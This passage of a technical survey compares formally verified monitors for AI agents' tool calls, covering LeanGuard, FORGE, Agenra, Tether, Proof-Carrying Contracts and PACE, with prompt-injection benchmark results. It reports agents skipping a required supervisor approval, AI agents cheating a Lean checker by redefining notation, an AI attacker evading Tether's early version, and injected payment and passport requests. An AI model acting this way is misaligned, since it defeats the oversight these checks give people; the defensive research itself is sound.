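Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the agent serves simulated customers of a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company, each with written rules. The researchers turned the rules a monitor could enforce into 45 formal rules for 43 tools. DTap tests whether the agent resists malicious instructions, either in the user's request (direct attacks) or in material the agent reads (indirect attacks).

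| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard, bare refusal | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran (τ²-bench) | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed (τ²-bench) | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded (DTap) | 57.9% | not tested | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded (DTap) | 22.3% | not tested | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed (DTap) | 53.1% | not tested | 12.5% |

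The zeros follow from the design, since a forbidden call here means one that LeanGuard's policy refuses. The 33 forbidden calls made without the guard are more informative. They all changed the state of the simulated business, and about half broke a rule about order, such as the rule that an agent must look up a flight before cancelling it. These calls occurred in only 28 of 1,390 conversations, though the count is a minimum because the researchers could not check afterwards whether the customer had consented.

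Task completion fell by 1.8 points when the agent received feedback on which rule it had broken, a drop that could be due to chance. It fell by 3.8 points when calls were refused without explanation, which was probably not due to chance. Retail tasks fell more than the average, by 7.9 points even with feedback. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's own and blocked 158 calls across the two guarded set-ups, which may account for some of the loss.

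The DTap results come from a severe policy that let agents read customers' records and public data but not change anything, so Alice's agent could never have paid anyone. The ban on changes blocked many attacks, but it also blocked useful work. In the medical tests, agents could not even register patients, so most later steps failed. The telecoms tests give a fairer picture because their legitimate tasks rarely required changes. In those tests, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%, and agents completed 75.3% of legitimate tasks with it and 75.1% without it.

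LeanGuard allowed no state-changing calls in the 289 DTap attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agent's reply, for example a false figure for a customer's bill.

FORGE's tests used stronger models. On τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together completed 81.5% of the airline tasks with the monitor and 74.7% without it. On the retail tasks, they completed 87.4% with it and 86.3% without. FORGE explains its refusals, and the gains came mainly on tasks where it had blocked something. GPT-5.2 improved most on the airline tasks, while Gemini did slightly worse. In another test, agents that assess drug side effects needed a supervisor's approval before consulting an official database. They skipped this step 40 times in 15 runs without FORGE and never managed to skip it with FORGE. Their answers were correct in every run, with or without FORGE.

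FORGE reduced task completion more on AgentDojo. Palumbo and colleagues started with a GPT-4o agent that already had a simple defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completed legitimate tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. They also used the same engine to run a stricter policy, which forbids consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. Under that policy, 0.6% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed only 33.2% of legitimate tasks. Since both tests used the same engine, the difference comes from the rules.

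### Permissions that run out

Suppose Alice's company limits her agent by number of payments instead of by amount. The agent has two permissions, which the engine tries in order. The first allows one payment to Brill, and the second allows one payment to Acme, so the agent can pay Acme and then Brill. If someone widens the first permission to cover either supplier, the Acme payment uses it up, and the engine refuses the payment to Brill because the second permission covers only Acme. Worse, the agent can now pay Acme twice.

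Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, use a similar example to show that a more generous policy can block legitimate work and allow harmful work at the same time. Choosing permissions more cleverly would not fully solve the problem. Suppose one permission covers paying Acme or Brill, and another covers paying Acme or a third supplier. When the agent asks to pay Acme, the engine has to use up one of the permissions with no information about whether the agent will next need to pay Brill or the third supplier.

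Agenra is a policy language whose engine, written in Lean, counts what each call uses up. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that no permission exceeds its quota. They also prove that a policy change preserves every sequence of calls that worked before, whatever its length, if each call that succeeds under the old policy also succeeds under the new one and the two policies' counters stay suitably related afterwards. Raising a quota always meets these conditions, as does adding a permission at the end of the list.

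The engine can also restrict where data comes from. Alice's company could require that Acme's bank account number match the one in its supplier register. An invoice with a different account number would then fail the check, however official it looked. If the number in the register were wrong, the payment would still go to the wrong account.

These guarantees assume that the agent makes one call at a time. They also depend on unproved Python code that translates policies and runs the tools, and on correct descriptions of what each tool does. In one test, the description of a batch tool left out some of its effects, and the engine allowed an undeclared deletion. A failed call still uses up its quota.

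Shivakumar and colleagues tried their method on 51 policy changes they had written. It certified all 21 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. It also certified a real change that raised a message quota from five to ten in an open-source app builder. Checking a change took about a tenth of a second. Such a certificate does not show that a change is safe. In an application that should send a report only once, the method certified raising the quota to two, which allowed a second approved send.

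### When the agent runs shell commands

Engines that check tool calls have trouble with a call such as "run this script", because the name and arguments don't show what the script will do. When LeanGuard cannot determine a call's effect, it blocks the call. General shell commands made up almost half of the 5,792 DTap calls it blocked for this reason.

Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), developed mostly at Google, finds out what a command does by running it. It gives the command a disposable copy of the file system, records the program's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic. It then translates what happened into a few basic actions, such as "copy" and "upload". A policy engine in Lean decides whether to keep the changes and release the traffic.

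The engine attaches labels to files and passes them on when the agent copies data from one file to another. Suppose a file containing Alice's bank password is labeled "secret". Tether allows the agent to upload a harmless report, but if the agent then copies the password into the report and repeats the same command, Tether blocks the upload because the report has inherited the label.

Sistla and colleagues prove several properties of the engine. Adding a permissive rule to a policy never overrides a refusal by another rule in that policy, no rule can bypass a policy that the company has marked as required, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. These proofs start from the basic actions, so they don't cover the translation from the program's behaviour into those actions. The researchers instead checked that step with random tests and attacks by another AI agent. The attacks succeeded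 40% of the time against an early version, partly because it didn't handle one way of giving a file two names. None succeeded against the third version.

In replays of recorded sessions from two benchmarks for coding and system administration, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless sessions. With Tether's policy added to its instructions, Auto Mode interrupted fewer harmless sessions (3.5%) but caught fewer attacks (89.2%).

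These figures cover only sessions in which Tether could model every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judgements about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. They had also refined their policy on sessions from the benchmarks, so a new company should expect more mistakes at first. Tether can read encrypted web traffic only when it goes to the simulated services in its tests. With a real bank, it could detect that a script was contacting the bank, but not whether it was paying 900 euros or 9,000.

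### How the guarantees compare

| System | What the proof or argument establishes | Code it covers | What has to hold as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | An allowed call satisfies the policy's independent definition | The evaluator that decides live calls | The adapter reports true facts, and every call passes through the engine |
| Cedar | Seven properties, such as "any applicable forbid means refusal" | A Lean model of the engine | The Rust engine behaves like the model, which random tests support |
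| FORGE | A forbidden action never runs (an argument from the design) | The monitor as a whole | The graph omits no relevant influence, and every action passes through the monitor |
| Agenra | No permission exceeds its quota, and certified changes preserve old workflows | The Lean core that decides live calls | The Python layer and tool descriptions are correct, and calls run one at a time |
| Tether | Refusals and required policies stay in force whatever rules a company adds | The Lean policy engine | The translation from program behaviour to basic actions misses nothing |

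LeanGuard gives the most direct guarantee for a structured call like `pay`, because its theorem connects the running code's answer to the policy's meaning. Tether's theorem is weaker but may give more protection when an agent has a shell, because it applies to actions that would never reach LeanGuard as recognisable calls.

### The case against a proof for every call

A serious objection to proof-carrying authorization is that a proof from the agent adds nothing to enforcement if a policy engine already proved correct can decide the call in milliseconds.

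Suppose a policy engine allows a call exactly when the call satisfies the policy, as Sankar and colleagues prove for theirs. A sound proof checker accepts a proof only if the call satisfies the same policy, so given the same facts, the engine allows every call that the checker accepts. The engine may also allow calls that the checker would not, because an agent may fail to find a proof for a payment that it is entitled to make. Requiring a proof therefore stops no policy violations beyond those the engine already stops, and it can block payments that the policy permits.

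The proof also doesn't reduce what has to be trusted outside the engine. A wrong ledger total causes errors in the checker as much as in the engine, and a payment that bypasses one would also bypass the other. The checker may even add a risk, because it has to process a complicated proof from an agent that an attacker may control, whereas an engine receives only the call.

Speed was one of the original reasons for having the requester build the proof, but it is no longer a reason to use proofs for policies like Alice's. Cedar's production engine took a median of 10 microseconds per decision in Disselkoen and colleagues' tests. FORGE took a median of 0.19 milliseconds at the server with 32 agents running at once, even though it consults a graph of past events. Both are faster than Bauer's improved prover for web pages, although the prover ran on much older hardware.

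Garg argued that the requester often knows which of several routes to permission applies. The agent can use that knowledge to send the right credentials, and the engine can still do the reasoning itself.

Auditors can check a past decision by rerunning the engine instead of relying on a proof as a record, as they can with Uchibeke's passport system. Sankar and colleagues reran all 7,720 decisions that LeanGuard had made in its τ²-bench runs and got the same answer every time.

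The objection applies fully to a company that checks its own agent against a spending limit and a supplier list. Replies must rely on cases where no engine can decide the policy quickly, or where the party bearing the risk, such as a bank, has no reason to trust the company's engine.

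## Requiring a proof with every call

A policy engine has to decide every request itself, so it can enforce only rules that a program can decide when the request arrives. Proof-Carrying Contracts, a system that Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026, removes that limit by making the agent supply a proof with each tool call, which the trusted side only has to check. The design also covers clients who hire an agent from a firm they have no reason to trust.

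### What the parties sign

In the researchers' main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Both sides sign a formal contract:

| Part | What it is | In the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the tools would report, at one instant, about everything the contract covers | Money committed, bookings, hotel ratings, who has received the passport, the visa's status and the time |
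| Clauses | Conditions that must hold at every instant | Commitments of at most 2,000 euros, including fees; passport only to the consulate; a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 for every booked hotel |
| View | The part of the state that the agent can see | All records and retrieved messages, but not the contents of the passport |
| Tools | Operations that the agent can request | Rate a hotel, book, download mail, send the passport, settle |
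| Goal | The condition for payment | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Control step | An operation that only the trusted side can run | Start the contract, or end it with a refund if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

The clauses describe acceptable states, and there are no separate rules about which bookings to allow. Each tool comes with a model that connects the clauses to calls by listing the states a call might lead to from a given starting state. The list includes states that occur while the call is running and states that result from changes the call doesn't cause, such as the arrival of new mail. A model may include states that never occur, but it must include every state that can. For a booking, it has to cover a confirmation, a rejection and no answer.

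The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that also serves as the reference monitor. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros until the work is done. The agent can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. It sends the Airlock each tool call with a proof written in Lean. The Airlock determines what the agent has to prove and runs the call only if the proof passes its check.

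The agent can't be allowed to choose the statement it proves, because it could then prove something irrelevant. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents cheated a Lean submission system by changing its notation. If an agent redefines the notation, text that looks like "this booking keeps within the budget" can mean "true", which anyone can prove. The Airlock can avoid this by building the statement directly in the internal language of Lean's proof checker, where the agent's notation has no effect.

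### What the agent has to prove

Suppose the agent wants to call tool T with input i, and its current view is v. Write `C(s)` for "state s satisfies all the clauses" and `D(i, s, s′)` for "the model of T allows state s′ during or after a call that starts in state s". A state is active if the contract has started and not yet ended. The obligation is:

```
for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s):
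    (1)  there is some s′ with D(i, s, s′), and
    (2)  for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′)
```

Here the parties agree on who may do what when they sign the contract, and each proof is about the possible effects of one call. In proof-carrying authorization, by contrast, a proof derives a permission from signed statements.

The first line of the obligation accounts for what the agent can't see. Several states may match the agent's view, and its proof must cover all of them because it can't tell which one is real. In the travel contract, the agent can see how much money it has committed. If the contract hid that figure, a state with 2,000 euros already committed would also match the view, and the agent could never prove that it may book a room that costs money.

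Condition 2 requires the clauses to hold whatever happens during the call. If a model allows no states for some call, condition 2 is automatically true of that call, because there is no state in which a clause could fail. Condition 1 blocks such empty proofs.

Empty models are common because contracts use them to express preconditions. The model of `settle`, the tool that releases the agency's fee, allows no states unless the goal holds. If only condition 2 were required, the agent could prove its obligation and collect the 300 euros before making any bookings. Condition 1 is false in that situation, so the agent can't prove the obligation when both conditions are required.

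### The travel contract, call by call

Suppose the agent has booked the first night for 900 euros at Hotel Aurora, which has a recorded rating of 8, and now wants to book the second night there. The booking either fails, which leaves the total at 900 euros, or goes through:

| Price of the second night | Total if the booking fails | Total if it goes through | Provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 euros | 900 | 1,900 | Yes |
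| 1,200 euros | 900 | 2,100 | No |

The proof for 1,000 euros needs only a little arithmetic and the hotel's rating. The obligation for 1,200 euros is false, so a sound checker won't accept any proof of it. The proof has to cover every outcome the model allows, so it isn't enough that the hotel might turn the booking down and no harm would follow.

The totals count commitments, including any fees, not just completed charges. Like LeanGuard, the researchers' payment tool records each payment at its maximum charge before contacting the provider, and keeps the entry if the request times out. If Alice's limit were a clause on such a ledger, her agent could never prove that it may pay Acme 900 euros a second time.

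A second night at 1,000 euros would leave only 100 euros for the third. The Airlock would still allow the booking, because the obligation covers only the contract's clauses, not the goal. An agent can therefore follow the contract and still make its task impossible.

The agency's agent tries to book a room for 260 euros at Hotel Belvedere, a partner that pays the agency a commission. The price is acceptable, but nobody has rated the hotel, so a booking would break the rating clause and the agent has no valid proof. The agent then requests a rating from the "expert" that the two sides have agreed on, a particular AI model with a fixed prompt that judges hotels from photos and reviews. The expert gives Belvedere a 5. When the agent asks again for a better rating, it receives the same 5 from the records.

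Next, the agent downloads its email and finds a message, supposedly from the visa office, asking for the passport to be sent to another address. The agent believes it and requests the transfer. The tool's model includes a state in which that address has received some or all of the passport. The clauses allow only the consulate to receive it, so the request fails. The agent can't copy the passport into an ordinary message either, because it never sees the contents.

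The Airlock checks only what the calls could do, so it doesn't have to recognise the commission or the prompt injection. This also means it stops an injected instruction only if following it would break a clause. The injected payment to Brill breaks none of Alice's limits, so her agent could prove that the payment complies with the contract, unless the contract had a clause about orders.

Finally, the agent asks for its fee. Its first attempt fails because the consulate has not yet decided on the visa. Once all three bookings are on record and the consulate has granted the visa, a one-word Lean proof, `decide`, establishes the goal. The Airlock then releases the 300 euros, and the family cannot withhold them.

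### When the state changes before the call runs

Finding and checking a proof takes time, so the state may change before the call runs. Garg and Pfenning's file system copied the changeable conditions into a procap and tested them at the moment of access. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, there may be no program that can test the clauses, so the proof has to allow for changes in advance.

While the agent works on its proof, the Airlock keeps repeating the control step. Each time, the control step reads the state and then waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. The agent's request names the view that it started from and a number n, and its proof has to establish a delayed obligation:

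```
for all active states s and u:
    if View(s) = v and C(s), and
       at most n control steps can lead from s to u,
    then (1) and (2) hold for a call that starts in u
```

If more than n control steps have passed by the time the Airlock accepts the proof, the call doesn't run. The Airlock also rejects a proof based on a view from before the agent's last call, and it accepts each proof for only one call.

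Ciliberto and colleagues describe a company that lets an agent run cloud computing jobs within a budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the current jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and shutting them down takes up to 5 minutes. The clause keeps enough money in reserve for a shutdown:

`bill so far + (cost per minute × minutes to shut down) ≤ budget`

The control step waits 10 minutes at a time for as long as that is safe, so each step can add 20 euros to the bill. The bill stands at 900 euros when the agent decides to add a job that costs 3 euros a minute. The new job would raise the necessary reserve from 10 to 25 euros. If starting it takes no time, the agent's choice of n has these consequences:

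| n | Highest possible bill when the call runs | With the reserve | Provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 925 | Yes |
| 3 | 960 | 985 | Yes |
| 4 | 980 | 1,005 | No |

So the agent has about half an hour to find a proof and have the checker accept it. A larger n gives the agent more time, but the proof must then cover more possible states, and at n = 4 the obligation becomes false.

### From single calls to the whole contract

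The main theorem about Proof-Carrying Contracts is that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it ends, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The argument is by induction. The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. Every later operation keeps them true throughout, so they still hold when the next one begins. The parties supply a proof of this for the control step before the contract starts, and the agent supplies one for each of its own calls. The theorem relies on assumptions about the checker, the tools and the host computer, but not about the agent's intentions or competence.

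Under a second theorem, a contract can end in at most one of three ways: it never starts because the initial conditions don't hold, the agent proves the goal and the Airlock pays the agent, or the control step terminates the contract. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins payment or termination by then.

Neither theorem guarantees that the agent will finish its task, or that a bank will complete a transfer after the Airlock requests it. The theory also covers only one agent under one contract. The researchers wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean, so a program has checked the theorems.

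### Certificates that the agent doesn't write

Three other designs from 2026 attach a formal check or certificate to each call, but in all of them the trusted side does the proving. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Hoare logic, a method of reasoning about programs that gives each step a precondition and a postcondition. The agent proposes an action, and a small runtime checks the precondition, performs the action, checks the postcondition and issues a certificate. A session's certificates form a chain in which each action must start from the state where the previous one ended.

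A program can decide all of these conditions, so Koomullil's runtime is effectively a policy engine that also produces a proof. The runtime checks the postcondition only after the action has run, which is too late to stop a bad payment. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the agent has to rule out bad outcomes before the action runs.

Koomullil tested the checks before execution on an agent that managed files in a sandbox. In a preliminary trial, the agent's model, GPT-5, refused almost all malicious instructions, so for the main test Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's sessions. The runtime blocked 12 of them (67%), well below the preregistered target of 95%. A simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither method blocked any of six legitimate destructive actions, such as permitted deletions.

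Five of the six unsafe actions that got through were deletions, which the policy allowed up to a limit of five per session. The sixth moved a recently modified file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on a file's age. All six complied with the policy as written, so requiring a proof from the agent would not have stopped them.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a Lean check before each financial transaction. An AI system called Aristotle first translates a firm's written rules into Lean. One sample rule forbids trades of more than 10% of the capital the firm has available that day. When an agent proposes a trade, other software fills in the figures, and the trade goes ahead only if Lean can prove that it satisfies the rules.

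The paper reports no experiments. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from AWS, which measured how long Cedar's Lean model takes to evaluate a request, not how long Lean takes to prove anything. Rashie argues that checks will be fast because the system constructs its proofs in advance. But nobody knows the size of a trade until the agent proposes it, so at least the last step of the proof has to wait until then. Lean's automation could probably supply that step quickly for a 10% limit, though an ordinary comparison of two numbers would also check the limit. The paper also calls a trade "refuted" when Lean finds no proof, although the trade may still comply.

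*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each call two certificates. For the path certificate, PACE keeps a graph of where data came from and works out which links it must cut to keep secret or untrusted data from reaching a dangerous effect. Cutting a link often means blocking the call. The effect certificate lists the call's effects and matches each one with a permission that PACE has derived from the user's own request. Verifiers then recheck both certificates against the recorded evidence.

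The paper describes two configurations. In the certified one, the call that finally runs must respect the cut and pass the effect check. The other configuration can restore a call that the path check blocked if the call passes the effect check. This configuration can also repair a call and run it without a second effect check.

Even if Alice had asked her agent to pay any approved supplier, the path check would block the injected payment to Brill because its details come from an untrusted email. If the effect check accepted the payment as part of her request, the lenient configuration could restore it, but the certified configuration would not. The certified configuration might well refuse the genuine Acme payment too, because its details come from an untrusted document.

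All of the experiments used the lenient configuration, so their strong results don't measure the certified one. Across eight benchmarks and three models, the lenient configuration had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. In a smaller test where a search program adapted its attacks to the defence, 21 of 30 succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against PACE.

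In a further experiment on a sample of AgentDojo tasks, an agent based on a Qwen model completed 76.8% of the tasks with no defence, 67.2% with the lenient configuration and 13.6% with the path check alone. The certified configuration can't restore calls that the path check blocks, so it could also prevent the agent from completing many of these tasks. Li and colleagues attribute most of the protection to the effect check, which was enough to stop every attack on this sample.

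### When no engine can decide the rule

Ciliberto and colleagues use a theorem to answer the objection that an agent's proof adds nothing to enforcement if a verified policy engine can already stop every violation. They call a check safe if every call it admits would satisfy conditions 1 and 2 in every state that the agent can't rule out. Their obligation is the most permissive safe check that uses the same models and view, so any call that a safe policy engine admits also satisfies the obligation. If no program can decide the obligation in every case, a safe engine must refuse some calls that satisfy it.

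They illustrate the difference with the travel budget. A rule that caps each of the three nights at 600 euros keeps the total under 2,000 euros. But it also blocks a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though the total is only 1,900.

This example shows only that the 600-euro rule is crude. An engine could add each booking to the total and compare the result with 2,000 euros, as LeanGuard can do for Alice's invoices. It would then allow every sequence of bookings that fits the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that an engine can enforce the exact rule if a program can decide it and someone has derived it from the contract.

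Deriving the obligation can be the hard part. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car, where describing a crash is easy but listing every situation in which braking or steering could lead to one is much harder. Their system derives the obligation automatically, so nobody has to write that list. Even so, the agent need not supply the proof. For simple clauses, the Airlock could form the obligation and run Lean's automation itself.

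The theorem matters more when the clauses are undecidable, because then no engine can be both safe and complete. The agent won't find every proof either, because it has limited time and some true statements have no proof in a given logic. The practical advantage is that the Airlock accepts any valid argument, so an agent can use a new method or a better prover without anyone changing the trusted software.

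Requiring a proof might help with a call such as "run this script", because no program can determine for every script whether it stays within a spending limit. LeanGuard would block the call, and Tether would try it out first. But an agent that has written its own script could prove that the script never commits more than 100 euros, whatever data it reads. Someone would first have to describe the scripting language and the payment service precisely in Lean, which is a much larger job than writing the travel contract.

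### Parties who distrust each other

The family can't inspect the agency's agent, and the agency may worry that the family will refuse to pay. Before signing the contract, both sides verify which software the Airlock is running, so they don't have to trust whoever hosts it. Once they sign, the agency can't break the contract's clauses, and the family can't block a payment after the agent has proved the goal.

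Most of this would work equally well with a policy engine. The two sides need an open program that neither controls, which holds the money and applies the conditions they agreed on. Checking the goal in the travel contract means looking up three bookings and a visa record, which an engine could do without a proof from the agent.

Proofs are more useful to a party that deals with many others. With a general logic like Appel and Felten's, a bank could use one program to check proofs from all its business customers, even if each had its own kind of payment rules. The bank would still need each customer's policy, but it would not have to rely on the customer's software to give the right answer.

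### Checking a decision afterwards

The Airlock logs its readings and every accepted request with its proof, and both parties can read the log. An auditor can recheck those proofs with different software. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that several independent checkers can examine the same proof before a call runs. If all of them have to accept it, the result is reliable as long as at least one checker is sound.

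An auditor who reruns the policy engine instead of checking a stored proof gets an answer only as reliable as the engine. The proof is better evidence for an auditor who can't access the engine or has no reason to trust it.

An auditor who wants proofs can get them from the policy engine instead of the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues note that once a policy has been proved safe, software can produce a proof for every call it allows by evaluating the policy and applying the general theorem to that call. A company could therefore let its engine make the decisions and store a proof for each one. The agent would have to supply a proof only for a call that the engine's rules don't cover.

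### Whether agents can find the proofs in time

No call runs without an accepted proof, so an agent that can't find proofs is safe but useless. AI systems have become good at writing Lean proofs. According to Rashie, the AI system Aristotle wrote Lean proofs for five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 2* (2026) describes six AI sub-agents that break a theorem into lemmas, look for counterexamples, prove the lemmas separately and assemble the results. They solved 30 of 34 challenges in theoretical computer science without human help. The other four carried 400 of the 1,000 points, so they were probably much harder.

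Mathematicians who accept machine-written proofs already treat them much as the Airlock does. *From Agents to Axioms* describes a Lean library on statistical learning theory with 412 theorems and lemmas. Its maintainers treat any machine-written change as an untrusted proposal and accept it only after Lean has checked it and an audit has confirmed that the proofs use no unapproved assumptions.

Success on difficult mathematics is encouraging, but it doesn't establish whether a prover can respond within the half-hour of the cloud example, or at a reasonable cost for a 900-euro invoice. Ciliberto and colleagues report no measurements of proof-search time or task success. They propose measuring how long agents take to find proofs, how many requests expire before a proof is found, how many tasks the agents complete and what the whole system costs compared with other safeguards. Counting completed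 tasks would prevent a system that refuses everything from scoring well.

The researchers expect reusable software modules to make most proofs short. For example, a payment module's developers could prove once that a payment never commits more than its stated maximum. An agent booking a hotel could then cite that result and prove only that the maximum fits within the remaining budget. The agent's own model doesn't need to be able to write Lean, because a separate prover can write the proofs.

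Short proofs would make the system practical, but if Lean's automation can prove an obligation in one line, a policy engine could probably decide it without a proof. An agent is most likely to run out of time on the obligations that an engine can't decide. Per-call proofs therefore make most sense when an action is important enough to wait for and the rule is too open-ended for an engine. Alice's payment to Acme doesn't meet these conditions, but letting her agent run its own code on the company's accounts might.

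## Explaining a refusal and correcting the call

When a monitor refuses a call, the agent can try again, look for a missing credential, ask Alice or give up. An explanation helps it choose, and also lets Alice or an auditor find out later why a payment did or didn't go through.

An explanation of an allowed call lists rules and facts that were enough to permit it. An explanation of a refused call identifies the rule that failed, the fact that was missing, or the smallest change that would alter the decision. Both explain the policy decision, not the agent's motives, and the model's own account of those motives may be inaccurate.

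| Call | Decision | Explanation | Smallest change that alters the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Acme 900 euros on invoice 4417, with all credentials | Allow | Alice's delegation covers approved suppliers up to 1,000 euros per invoice, Acme is approved, the ledger shows no earlier payment and the month has not ended | None needed |
| The same call without the supplier list | Refuse | The monitor has no statement from Purchasing that Acme is approved | Attach the list |
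| The same call again after the payment went through | Refuse | 900 + 900 exceeds 1,000 | Reduce the amount to 100 euros |

The change in the last row would satisfy the policy, but Acme would then receive 1,000 euros for a 900-euro invoice.

### Why refusals are harder to explain

The proof can explain why a call was allowed. *The Role of Abduction in Declarative Authorization Policies* (Becker and Nanz, 2007) shows how a policy engine can record its proof as a graph in which each conclusion points to the rule and facts behind it. Software can then turn the graph into an ordinary sentence, such as "the agent may pay Acme because Acme is an approved supplier and the total is within Alice's limit". One proof is enough, even if the policy would permit the payment on other grounds.

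To justify a refusal, the monitor has to establish that no proof exists. Suppose the company also allows a payment to an unlisted supplier if a director has signed for it. The monitor then has to establish that no director has signed for the payment to Acme, as well as that Acme is not on the list. If the search for a proof runs out of time, the monitor has not established that none exists.

A proof checker can report which step of the agent's proof failed, but a different proof might succeed. The server in Bauer and colleagues' 2002 web system gave even less information, discarding a bad proof and sending the same challenge again. This was enough because a properly formed proof could fail only if the student's proxy had guessed the server's clock wrong. The proxy would then adjust its guess and try again.

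For some logics, a program can justify a refusal with a countermodel, which describes a situation where the policy and all the credentials hold but the requested conclusion is false. If the agent leaves out the supplier list, for example, a countermodel could describe a case where Alice has delegated, the agent has asked and the ledger is empty, but Acme is not an approved supplier. Nothing the monitor has accepted rules out that case, so the permission doesn't follow.

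Genovese, Garg and Rispoli's *Labeled Sequent Calculi for Access Control Logics* (2012) gives a procedure that finds either a proof or a countermodel for a constructive logic with `says` and "speaks for". In its example, an administrator's approval is enough to delete a file. The administrator trusts Bob to decide whether to delete it, and a colleague speaks for Bob, but nobody has asked for the deletion.

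The countermodel has three "worlds", which represent possible states of knowledge, and a record of which worlds each principal considers possible. `A says s` holds in a world if s holds in every world that A considers possible from there. "Delete the file" is false in all three worlds. So in the starting world, neither the administrator nor Bob nor the colleague says it, yet all three rules hold. Anyone can check this world by world, so a countermodel can certify a refusal, just as a proof can certify a permission.

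Genovese and colleagues point out that such a procedure can always work only if the logic is decidable. Appel and Felten's higher-order logic is undecidable, so no procedure can do the same for every request in it. Even for their own logic, Genovese and colleagues warn that the computation may be too slow in practice. A countermodel is also of limited use to an agent trying to get the payment through, because it doesn't directly identify what the agent should add.

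### Finding the missing credential

Abduction is reasoning backwards from a conclusion to facts that would support it. In access control, it means finding credentials that, together with the policy, would permit the request. Becker and Nanz added abduction to an engine for Datalog policies. The engine works backwards from the request through the rules. When it reaches a condition such as `approved(Acme)`, it looks for a matching fact as usual, but it also tries assuming the condition and adds it to a list of assumptions. Each successful derivation ends with such a list, which is empty if the request is already permissible.

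In one example, a company lets an employee read a folder if she belongs to a certain work group or is a manager. An employee who forgets to submit her group credential would normally see only "access denied". With abduction, the system can tell her that either a group credential or a manager credential would have been enough.

There are usually infinitely many answers, because adding an irrelevant credential to a sufficient set gives another sufficient set. The engine discards answers that contain irrelevant credentials or are special cases of other answers. Some policies still produce infinitely many. For example, if anyone who can read a file may delegate that right, the missing credentials could be one delegation from an authorized reader, a chain of two, a chain of three and so on. Becker and Nanz suggest showing the simplest answers first or limiting the number of missing facts. They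 also describe a test that identifies policies for which the search is certain to end.

The longer chains can be useful. Becker and Nanz describe a user who submits a job to a computing cluster and wants to know in advance which credentials it will need. She can't delegate access to her data file directly, because she doesn't know which machine will run the job. In the answer with two delegations, she delegates to the cluster's scheduler, which delegates to whichever machine it selects. Alice's agent could ask a similar question before starting a long task, instead of discovering a missing credential halfway through.

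In *Abductive Authorization Credential Gathering* (2009), Becker, Mackay and Dillaway reduce communication by using abduction to work out a specification of all the missing credentials without contacting the organisations that issue them. Software then collects the credentials in a single pass. The 2002 web proxy alternated between fetching credentials and attempting a proof.

Genovese and colleagues extended abduction to their richer logic. For the file example, their procedure finds that the deletion would follow if the administrator, Bob or the colleague asked for it. They prove that adding any set of credentials that satisfies the procedure's answer makes the request provable. The procedure proposes only facts and principals' statements of facts, not new "speaks for" delegations, because the researchers wanted credentials that are easy to justify.

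Abduction finds credentials that would be sufficient to permit a call, but it doesn't determine whether anyone should issue them. If Brill were not on the approved list, the engine could correctly report that Purchasing's approval would permit a payment to Brill, even if Brill didn't deserve it. An extra credential also wouldn't make the second Acme payment permissible, because the monitor refuses that payment based on what the ledger already contains.

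The same search can reveal unintended permissions before anyone makes a request. Becker and Nanz tested a health-records policy meant to stop patients from reading their own psychiatric notes unsupervised. The engine found that a patient could read them if she was also a certified psychiatrist and had consented to treat herself.

### What an explanation gives away

An explanation may also help an attacker. Suppose Brill's email asks for 5,000 euros, the monitor reports to the agent that the limit is 1,000 euros per invoice, and the agent repeats this in its reply. Brill can then send an invoice for 950 euros. Unexplained refusals would slow Brill down but not stop it from finding the limit. If Brill could submit as many invoices as it liked, it could find any limit between 0 and 10,000 euros to the nearest euro in 14 attempts by halving the range each time.

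Kapadia and Sampemane (2004), in *Know Why Your Access Was Denied*, studied how to give refused users helpful feedback while controlling how much of the policy it reveals. Becker and Nanz say that the resulting system lists conditions under which the policy would allow access, and that a separate disclosure policy restricts what the user sees. They propose a similar filter for their own answers. A simpler option is to mark conditions that the engine must never suggest, but a hidden condition may be the only one the user needs to meet.

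The 2002 web system kept parts of its policy secret by revealing the rules for a directory's contents only to clients with access to that directory. The server also sent the same challenge whether or not the requested page existed, so a stranger could not learn from it which pages existed. Alice's company could give the same reply for a disputed invoice and for one that doesn't exist.

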